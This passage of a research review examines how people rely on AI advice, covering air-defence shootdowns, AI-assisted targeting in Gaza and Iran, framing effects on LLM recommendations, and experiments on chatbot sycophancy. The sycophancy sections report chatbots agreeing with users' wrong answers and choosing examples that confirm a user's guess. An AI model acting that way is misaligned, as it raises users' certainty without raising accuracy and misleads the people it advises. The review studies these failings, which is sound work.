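The study also has more direct evidence on whether people used the advice well. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that went from wrong to right, rather than from right to wrong, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at choosing when to follow it. But knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned here either, and people who have it may also be more careful or better educated.

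The later study offers little support for the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. Their average background score was much higher than the public's (0.41 against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1), which should put them past the peak of the curve. But when Kahn and colleagues included the score in their model, it did not predict who would follow wrong advice. They tested only for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a curve, but other differences between the groups remain likely explanations.

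People who were better at the task also relied less on the AI. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every picture right. Teaching people to recognise aircraft may therefore protect them as much as teaching them about AI, as long as they are more accurate than the system.

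### What military training would have to teach

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI. The declaration calls for training to help personnel understand what their systems can do and to reduce automation bias.

The two disasters are a better guide to what such training should contain. Patriot crews practised reacting quickly, which was useful against ballistic missiles but gave them little practice at questioning a label. After Flight 655, Fogarty recommended exercises in which some of the approaching drones would fly like airliners and send civilian codes while close to simulated enemies. Crews would have to practise holding fire as well as firing.

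Crews had gained little practice of this kind from ordinary service in the Gulf. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the region every week, but crews rarely encountered one that looked suspicious. A sailor could easily have come to assume that any aircraft that needed challenging was probably military.

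Training alone would not remove the other causes. The Department of Defense investigation also recommended showing altitude on the large screens and making the code reader follow the selected aircraft. These changes would have made the crew's two most important mistakes less likely, however well the crew had been trained.

Orders also affect whether crews fire. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, told crews to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if they were short of time and it had not sent a correct transponder reply. Crews that follow this rule may fire on an unidentified airliner even if they have no bias for or against the machine.

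Researchers could test whether training works by randomly assigning serving crews to different courses and then testing them in a simulator under time pressure. The test would need to include wrong labels, correct labels that look implausible, and threats that trigger no alert.

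## Approving air strikes on a machine's recommendation

Officers who plan air strikes choose their targets, whereas an air-defence crew has to deal with whatever aircraft approaches it. Software can now offer these officers far more candidates than human analysts could find. For each one, an officer must judge whether a person belongs to an armed group or whether a building has a military use. Whether she approves the strike also depends on how sure she has to be and how many civilian deaths she will accept. Her commanders may set both limits, so a hasty approval does not necessarily mean that she trusts the machine too much.

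### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Israel's military was using a system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarises how the system reportedly worked. Lavender learned what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, using data such as photos, communication patterns and social media connections. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched. At one point, as many as 37,000 people had scores high enough to make them potential targets.

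The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian:

| | What the officers told reporters | What the military said |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of Lavender | Software that rates how likely a person is to be a militant | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, which makes no such prediction |
| Status of its output | A list of people to kill | Not a list of confirmed militants whom the military may attack |
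| Human review | Seconds per target, mostly to confirm that it was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 acceptable for each junior militant | Commanders weigh the expected harm of each strike individually |

The military and the officers contradict each other about what the software does. Their accounts of human review could both be true, because the military described its rules and the officers described their practice. Meyer could not verify the officers' accounts, and the military did not say how long its analysts spend on a target.

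The most widely repeated figure is that officers took about 20 seconds to approve a strike. According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, they did so knowing that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held across its list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 did not belong on it. If officers checked only that the target was a man, they could have caught only the women among those 3,700, so they must have rejected a very small share of Lavender's errors.

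The length of the list helps explain the haste. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. A commander who wants to use the whole list quickly has to find many more analysts or accept superficial checks.

### Whose decision the 20 seconds reflect

The officers' own accounts suggest that their orders explain the 20 seconds at least as much as automation bias, the explanation many commentators gave. Truthout, quoting the original investigation, reports that soldiers were told to treat Lavender's output as an order, not as something to check. One officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted for more. Another said he had added about 1,200 targets to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

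An officer who obeys an order not to check a machine's recommendations does not necessarily overrate the machine. She might have caught many of its errors if her commanders had given her time. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure for quantity and fatigue probably all contributed to the hurried reviews. It concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

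Lowering the threshold changes who dies even if the software stays exactly as accurate as before. A former British army officer quoted in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) said that Israeli target officers were content with a probability of about 80%, but might require 95% for a low-value target and accept 60% for a high-value one. If those probabilities were well calibrated, one strike in twenty would hit the wrong person at 95%, and four in ten would at 60%. (His account is hard to square with the cursory checks that +972's sources described for junior militants, and he is a single source.)

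Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike was allowed to kill. +972 Magazine's sources said that senior officials raised this limit sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, sometimes authorising hundreds of civilian deaths to kill one senior militant. A Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald also describes faster targeting and a higher tolerance for civilian casualties. The military says that its tools made targeting more accurate and that an officer must approve every strike.

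Another analysis from RUSI goes further and argues that Israel's surveillance of Gaza was so dense that its military foresaw most of the civilian deaths. If so, those deaths resulted from judgement rather than faulty perception. But according to Meyer, +972's sources also said that some systems often miscounted the people in a building, so the limits commanders set probably explain much of the pattern but not all of it.

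The Washington Post investigation also found that reports to senior leaders did not show how analysts had obtained the intelligence. A commander who doesn't know that a claim came from an algorithm can't defer to the algorithm or discount it, so training her to be sceptical of AI would not help.

### AI targeting in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone footage, radar data and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

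The Washington Post, as cited by Georgia Tech (2026), reported that the military combined Maven with Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic, to find targets and rank them in real time. The military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026).

These reports establish that AI played some part in most of the American strikes. How large a part is less clear, because software can "support" a strike by proposing the target or merely by sorting images for an analyst to study. The strike counts also don't show how often officers rejected a recommendation.

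The best-documented failure happened on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The reviewers blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.

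AI was only one of four causes, despite Erfan's headline, and the others may explain why people relied on it. An analyst with old images has little to check a recommendation against, and an office that has lost staff has fewer people to check it. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the American command responsible for the region later tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, although the United States had not officially accepted responsibility for the strike. A second AI check could catch this kind of mistake if it used newer or independent data, but it would probably confirm the error if it used the same old images.

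There is little evidence on whether such systems reduce civilian harm overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the system was introduced, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. Other things may have changed at the same time, so the rise does not show that Maven caused the harm.

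### An experiment with Israeli military personnel

This reporting cannot show how the same officer would have responded to the same intelligence from a human analyst. *Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026) tested this directly, using a close replica the researchers built of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. In two experiments, a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve simulated strikes.

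In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler (2025) set out their main comparison in advance. They would give participants intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts and test which source participants deferred to more. The scenarios also differed in how much the strike would harm civilians. In the second experiment, participants also saw three pieces of the data behind each recommendation, according to a reader's summary posted under Schneier's (2026) blog post about the study, *AI for Military Support*.

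Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports three results:

- Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the decision-support system.
- The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause high civilian harm.
- More detailed information eliminated the gap.

He gives the direction of these effects but not their size. He also says the study found no evidence of automation bias, which legal scholars often assume will lead officers to approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny.

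### What lower approval does and does not mean

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that military personnel automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. It is much weaker evidence about accuracy, because it measured willingness to approve a strike and not whether the target was correctly identified. An experimenter cannot observe automation bias or algorithm aversion without a known right answer.

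Comparing approval rates for strikes recommended by people and by software cannot rule out that participants rubber-stamped the software's recommendations. Suppose they approved 90% of strikes recommended by people and 80% of those recommended by software. They would be less willing to act on the software's recommendations, but if half of the ones they approved were wrong, most people would still call that rubber-stamping.

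The larger gap at high civilian harm can also arise without an irrational dislike of machines. Suppose an officer thinks a human analyst is 92% likely to be right about a target and the software 88%. If she needs to be 70% sure before a strike that endangers few civilians, she approves both recommendations. If she needs to be 90% sure when many civilians are at risk, she approves only the analyst's. Her caution about the software is sensible unless she has underrated its accuracy.

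The effect of extra detail is also ambiguous, because the gap could close if participants approved more of the software's strikes, fewer of the analysts', or both. More approvals would save civilian lives only if the detail helped participants see which strikes to refuse. Shandler and colleagues believe that it led to "more thoughtful evaluations", but in medicine, explanations often made people follow advice whether it was right or wrong.

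It is also unclear whether the gap disappeared. The study's abstract says that explanations reduce the aversion, while Shereshevsky writes that detail eliminated the gap. If each experiment had about 1,000 participants, split evenly between the two sources and making one decision each, a gap smaller than about six percentage points would not be statistically significant, so one could easily remain. If everyone in the second experiment saw the extra data, the apparent effect of that data comes from comparing two separate experiments, which is weaker evidence than randomly assigning it within one.

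An Australian experiment tested decisions that did have right answers. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed each of 81 trainee officers 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. The trainees controlled a simulated remote gun and had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels like those produced by image-recognition software, some had incorrect ones, and others had none.

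The labels made no significant difference to how often the trainees chose correctly. In the first of the two sets of clips, what the person was carrying mattered far more, and trainees were much less likely to choose correctly when it was a camera than when it was a rifle. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trusted what they saw over the labels, although the researchers had also warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Within the margin of error for one set of clips, correct labels could have raised the odds of a correct decision by about half or lowered them by a third.

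The trainees could look for a weapon, and the West Point cadets who resisted wrong advice about aircraft had a picture to check. But an officer reviewing a name on a list cannot see whether the man belongs to Hamas, so she has less reason to trust her own perception over the software's recommendation.

Both military experiments leave out much of what the Lavender sources described. Survey participants have no superior shouting for more targets, no list of thousands and no orders to accept the machine's output. They may also take more care because researchers are watching. The 20-second approvals are therefore compatible with the reluctance in *Black Box Warfare*, since people who would hesitate on their own can still approve nearly everything when the rules require it. To test this, researchers could give officers the same recommendations with and without a quota, and include some targets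 known to be wrong.

### How accurate targeting can still widen destruction

Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a greater danger than deference to machines. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the laws of war allow an army to strike any lawful target if doing so would not cause excessive civilian harm, but never require it to attack. Armies have held back for moral or practical reasons, and often because they could not find or attack every target.

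AI weakens the last of these restraints. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Even if all of these were genuine military targets and better information halved the average number of civilians killed per strike from two to one, attacking them all would raise civilian deaths from 200 a year to 18,250.

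An army might not attack every target that AI identifies, because it also needs aircraft, bombs and a reason to continue. But a shortage of targets has been a constraint before, and RUSI notes that earlier Israeli air campaigns ran out of them within weeks. Shereshevsky says this part of his argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without AI, or would attack as widely as their human analysts allowed.

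On this view, the reluctance found in his own experiment might slightly reduce the number of strikes, and explanations that remove that reluctance could speed them up. Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted by O'Connor, says of the war in Iran that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He adds that the systems do not address whether more strikes will bring victory. Nearly nine months after the first attacks, Iran was still striking American forces in the region.

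Shereshevsky and Shany propose tightening the law on civilian harm for AI-assisted strikes. One version would presume a strike illegal if the expected harm exceeded a fixed limit, and another would forbid strikes that harm civilians unless the target was high-value. Both would restrain an army even when it had identified its targets correctly. Shereshevsky acknowledges that lawyers would have to define "high-value", and that a defender might respond to stricter limits by placing more of its fighters among civilians.

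## How wording changes the advice and the decision

In the Israeli targeting experiments, people's willingness to approve a strike depended partly on whether the intelligence came from human analysts or software. People can also judge the same facts differently when the wording changes, which psychologists call a framing effect. In an AI-assisted decision, the user's wording can change the AI's advice, and the wording of that advice can change the user's decision.

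### The disease problem

In the classic example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between two programmes described in terms of lives saved, while another 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths.

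| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live | One-in-three chance that all 600 live, otherwise none | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | One-in-three chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die, so the two rows describe the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They explain that people see outcomes as gains or losses, and that each additional life saved or lost matters a little less than the last. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer the certain option. But 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people prefer the gamble when the choice is described in deaths.

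Wording can also change how people see a single option. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a "50% success rate" than a "50% failure rate". Negative wording made the treatment less attractive, but in the disease problem it made people more willing to gamble. The wording also seems to have changed people's perception of how well the treatment worked, whereas the two groups in the disease problem made different judgements from the same numbers.

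### When the user's wording changes the advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested whether LLMs' advice changes when a user words the same probability differently. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. One version of the question gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance of no positive financial outcome. The researchers also used success rates of 20%, 40% and 80%, and asked seven LLMs to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

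The two wordings produced different recommendations in 32.4% of cases. In 98.1% of these changes, one of the two recommendations was "uncertain". Reversals between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.63% of all cases. When the advice changed, it was nearly always more cautious for the question that mentioned failure. It went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 of the 2,153 changes and from "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681.

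| Model | Recommendation changed | Reversed between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the average considerably. The other six models average about 27%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the newest models available in late 2026. Those may do better, although GPT-5 was less consistent than the older GPT-4.1-mini.

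Even a change to or from "uncertain" may matter, because a person who hears "no" may drop a plan that she would have looked into further after hearing "uncertain". Three people also rated a sample of the answers without knowing which wording had produced each one. They thought that the answers to failure-worded questions made the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). Such advice could therefore affect how a user perceives her situation as well as her judgement.

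The benchmark measures consistency, not accuracy. Most of the scenarios have no single right answer because they leave out facts a good adviser would need, such as how large a loss the person could bear. If they did, at least one of the two answers would be wrong whenever the recommendation changed, so at least 16% of the answers would be wrong.

Wording may also carry information, since someone who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it. A human adviser might reasonably respond with more caution. But if an LLM infers a person's tolerance for risk from one phrase and doesn't tell her, she has no chance to correct the inference. It would be better for the LLM to ask her how much risk she is willing to take.

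### Stating the probability in one standard form

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on three of the models, using 32 scenarios they had rewritten in a more conversational style. First, they replaced the probability with a standard sentence giving both numbers, such as a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. Second, they left the wording alone and instructed the LLM to work out both probabilities and ignore how the user had phrased them.

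| Version | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| Conversational question | 34.2% |
| With an instruction to ignore the wording | 22.8% |
| With the standard sentence | 6.7% |

The standard sentence worked so well because it removed the difference between the two questions by giving the probability in identical words. Any remaining disagreement should be random variation. Even when the researchers repeated a conversational question word for word, the three LLMs changed their answers 7.1% of the time.

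The result shows that standardising the probability is worth doing, but not that software can do it reliably for real users. In the experiment, the researchers knew which sentence to replace. A patient might write that her doctor "wasn't too hopeful", or mention that two of her friends had relapsed. Software would have to turn such remarks into probabilities, and could get them wrong. Standardising also makes an LLM's advice consistent, but not necessarily right.

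### Whether reasoning or more information helps

LLMs that reason before answering may be less sensitive to wording. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between risky options. It found that wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models, according to *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026). However, Qwen3-VL-235B wrote out its reasoning in Zhang's benchmark and still changed its recommendation in more than a fifth of cases. The results may differ because a model can choose between two gambles by calculating their average outcomes, whereas a question about whether to quit a job leaves more room for wording to matter.

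Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether more information helps models that answer directly. They gave six LLMs the disease problem and three similar ones about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Without further information, the models chose the certain option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the question described losses. The researchers then let each model read up to four cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case.

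With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most models' results were between these extremes. The reductions may be misleading, because most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. Loss wording had pushed the models towards the gamble, so cards that pushed them away from it would narrow the gap even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before.

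Users rarely state probabilities so neatly, and they can frame a situation in many other ways. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral dilemmas, medical triage cases, court cases and conflicts between obligations to other people to emphasise different values, time horizons or more vivid details. These rewrites changed an average of 28.6% of decisions across three small open models. But paraphrases not meant to favour either side changed about 18%, so much of the instability had little to do with framing.

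That study's design also makes the effect of framing look larger than it would be in normal use. The researchers reworded each case to favour the option the model had originally rejected. Some of the rewording arguably changed the facts too. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a moderator might reasonably treat the two differently.

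### When the AI's wording changes the decision

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiment on the AI's wording in 2021, and reported it in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 lay people to read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

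Some participants had no AI advice. The others had advice from an LLM, which the researchers had either trained to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men or left unbiased in this respect. The advice took one of two forms:

- **Instruction:** a statement such as "our model thinks you should call for police help".
- **Flag:** the statement "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model favoured medical help.

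The results below are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference, and a ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to send the police to an African-American or Muslim man. For example, if participants sent the police to 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they sent the police to about 40% of African-American men.

| | No AI | Biased AI, instruction | Biased AI, flag |
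|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Lay people, African-American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Lay people, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios in the instruction column differ significantly from 1. Participants without AI treated the groups about equally, while those given biased instructions treated them unequally. Participants given biased flags decided much as those without AI did. Clinicians were about as susceptible to the biased advice as lay people.

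A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the flag's advantage over the instruction is statistically significant for Muslim men but could be due to chance for African-American men. The four groups in those two columns had only 79 to 103 people each. The text also stated the men's race and religion openly, which may have put participants on their guard. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name or an accent might have revealed biases that participants already had.

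A second set of odds ratios shows how strongly the AI's suggestion to send the police affected what participants did:

| Advice | Clinicians in group | Lay people in group | Effect on clinicians | Effect on lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased instruction | 87 | 114 | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Biased instruction | 90 | 103 | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 80 | 94 | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Biased flag | 79 | 97 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

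The flag protected participants' own judgement mainly because they largely ignored it. Lay people did not significantly respond to flags from either AI, so good flags would also have helped them little. Clinicians did respond to flags from the unbiased AI. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased AI recommended the police so often that clinicians found its flags unreasonable. If so, the flag helped clinicians tell good advice from bad, but the difference between clinicians' ratios for the two AIs is only borderline significant.

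It is unclear why people ignored the flag. Participants had instructions to send the police if the man might become violent, so a warning of violence was a reason to send them. Participants may have doubted the warning, or believed it but thought the risk too small to justify sending the police. They were not asked how dangerous they thought each man was, so the study cannot show whether the flag changed their perception.

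### Later experiments on instructions and information

Later research does not clearly favour either approach. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested both on 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other medical staff from six American health systems. Participants watched 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided, under time pressure, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a display summarised the patient's information, in others it also gave a recommendation at the end, and in the rest there was no AI support. The recommendations were right 75% of the time.

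Participants were correct about 56% of the time without AI and about two-thirds of the time with information and a recommendation, a significant improvement. Information alone did not significantly improve accuracy. But the difference between information alone and information with a recommendation was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish that adding the recommendation improved accuracy.

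The timing of the answers is another reason for caution, because in about a third of decisions with recommendations, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Recommendations that appeared after participants had chosen an answer did little harm but also led to few corrections. Participants corrected a wrong answer after a right recommendation in only 15 of 66 decisions, and gave up a right answer after a wrong recommendation in 2 of 31.

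These results are compatible with Adam's. People seem to follow instructions more than information, which helps when the AI is usually right and does harm when it is biased. The summaries in the trauma experiment also differed from Adam's flag, because they listed facts about the patient, such as abnormal vital signs, while the flag gave the AI's conclusion that the man might be violent.

Telling people the right choice can make their later decisions worse. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied about 300 chess players, who at critical moments sometimes saw the best move and sometimes saw only a message that the moment was important. Seeing the best move improved the immediate move more than the message did, but players then took longer and made more mistakes on later moves. The message improved both the immediate move and later ones. For expert players, it gave more than 70% of the immediate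 benefit of seeing the move, but weaker players gained less from it.

Chess players usually have time to think and can see the whole position, so the result may not carry over to a trauma room. But a trauma team, like a chess player, makes a series of connected decisions, and a doctor who has followed an instruction without working out the reason for it may be less prepared for the next decision. Adam's experiment could not measure this effect because each crisis call was a separate decision.

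The wording designers use to describe an AI's reliability also matters. Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to classify tissue images as healthy or diseased, with advice from a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one type of image. Before they started, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and others read nothing about its accuracy. On the images that the AI got wrong, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%.

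Vicente and Matute conclude that mentioning errors works better than mentioning accuracy. The order of the averages fits that conclusion, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. Only students who had read about the 20% error rate and those who had read nothing differed significantly, and only in the second half of the session with AI. The experiment is better evidence for warning people than for choosing one wording over the other.

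There is still little research on questions like these. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that researchers had examined few of the factors that might determine whether AI advice helps clinicians.

### From the question to the decision

No study appears to have followed a framing effect from a user's question to their final decision. Zhang and colleagues recorded what the LLMs advised but not what anyone did with the advice. Adam and colleagues recorded people's decisions, but the participants did not write the questions.

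LLMs can also change the framing of the material they summarise. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, asked four older models to summarise interviews and product reviews. Three changed the framing, for example from neutral to positive, in 14.5% to 16% of summaries, and the fourth did so in 34.5%. A commander or executive who reads only the summary cannot tell that the framing has changed.

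The effects of wording on a person and on the AI's advice could add up. Suppose a patient reads a leaflet that gives the chance that an operation will fail, then asks a chatbot about it in the same words. The leaflet may already have made her wary, and the chatbot is likely to be more cautious because of how she asked. She may take its answer as independent confirmation, although her worry and the advice both came partly from the same wording. A chatbot's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe, could make this worse.

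Multiplying the published rates would give a poor estimate of wording's total effect on decisions. If wording changed the advice 32% of the time and people acted on half of those changes, it would alter 16% of decisions through the advice alone. But nobody has measured how often people act differently on "uncertain" than on "no", and the leaflet would also affect the patient directly. Researchers could separate this direct effect from the effect through the advice by varying what the patient reads independently of what the chatbot receives.

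Until then, a user can apply Zhang's remedy by giving both probabilities in her question. Chandramouli and Gernand recommend testing a model with the question worded in more than one way. Starting a new conversation for each wording prevents the first from influencing the second answer. If the answers differ, the user should find out what else the decision depends on before relying on either.

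## Chatbots that raise certainty without raising accuracy

Chatbots react to how users word a question, and they also often agree with the opinions users state. This sycophancy comes partly from training, because developers reward chatbots for answers that people rate highly, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a study of models from seven families in which a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average. It also cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

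In those cases the chatbot endorses something false. Batista and Griffiths study a less obvious problem, in which the chatbot selects material that fits what the user already believes, though all of it may be true.

### How selected examples can mislead a rational person

Their model describes a person who is trying to work out a rule from examples:

1. She sees a first example, *d*₀, and forms beliefs about which rules could have produced it.
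2. She tells the chatbot her guess, *g*. The more she believes in a rule, the more likely she is to name it.
3. An impartial chatbot ignores the guess and gives her a new example, *d*₁, produced by the true rule. A sycophantic chatbot gives her an example produced by her guess.
4. She assumes that the example came from the true rule, and updates her belief in each possible rule, *h*, as probability theory requires:

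P(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ P(*d*₁ | *h*) × P(*h* | *d*₀)

Her new belief in a rule is proportional to her old belief multiplied by the chance that the rule would produce the new example. She reasons correctly, has no bias towards her own idea, and is mistaken only about where the examples come from.

Suppose 16 people see the numbers 2-4-6 and consider two rules equally likely: the broad rule "three even numbers", which is the true one, and the narrow rule "even numbers that go up by two". Assume that half the sequences the broad rule produces also go up by two. Eight people name the broad rule and eight name the narrow one. They all stick to their choice and receive three more examples from a sycophantic chatbot.

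The eight who named the narrow rule see only sequences such as 8-10-12. Each sequence is twice as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad rule, so their confidence in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. Of the eight who named the broad rule, seven should see at least one sequence that does not go up by two, which rules out the narrow rule. The eighth happens to see three sequences that all go up by two, and also becomes 89% sure of the narrow rule.

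| | Certain of the true rule | 89% sure of the wrong rule | Average belief in the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 0 people | 0 people | 50% |
| After a sycophantic chatbot | 7 people | 9 people | 50% |
| After an impartial chatbot | 14 people | 2 people | 89% |

With the sycophantic chatbot, everyone becomes much more certain, but the group as a whole is no closer to the truth.

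The same thing happens with any set of rules. To find the average new belief in a rule *h*, take each possible example *d*, and multiply a person's belief after seeing it by how often the chatbot shows it:

average new belief in *h* = Σ over *d* of [P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) ÷ Σ over *h′* of P(*d* | *h′*) P(*h′*)] × [Σ over *g* of P(*d* | *g*) P(*g*)]

The last bracket equals the denominator of the first, because people name each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it. The two cancel, leaving P(*h*), the belief people started with. The true rule does not appear in the calculation, so the average does not move towards it.

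The exact cancellation depends on that assumption about how people choose their guesses. If all 16 people slightly favoured the narrow rule and so named it, they would all become more confident in it, and the average would move away from the truth.

### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason's participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and proposed other sequences to discover the rule behind them. Most proposed sequences that fitted their guess, so they did not find out that the real rule was broader.

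In the new version the rule was "all three numbers must be even", and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. The 557 online participants went through three rounds, starting with 2-4-6. In each round they stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. They therefore saw only two new sequences before their final guess. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of the chatbot, including these four:

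| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Unmodified chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking, but none about which sequences to choose. With that one, 11.8% found the rule.

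People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the unmodified chatbot. They also found it more often than people who saw sequences chosen to contradict their guess. This may be because a sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but suggests "goes up by the same amount each time", which is also wrong. Random sequences may rule out several wrong ideas at once.

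The gap in confidence between these two groups is over 60 points, almost entirely because people who saw random sequences lost confidence. The unmodified chatbot raised confidence only slightly, but about 94% of its users ended up with a wrong rule, so they should have become less sure.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the unmodified chatbot behaves like one told to confirm the user's guess. The confidence results fit that conclusion well. The evidence on how often people found the rule is weaker, because they counted two rates as equivalent if they were within 11.9 points of each other, which is twice the rate for people using the unmodified chatbot. The experiment also had no group working without a chatbot, so it shows that the unmodified chatbot was a poor source of examples, but not that people would have done better alone. They might not have, since people in Wason's task also tended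 to confirm their own guesses.

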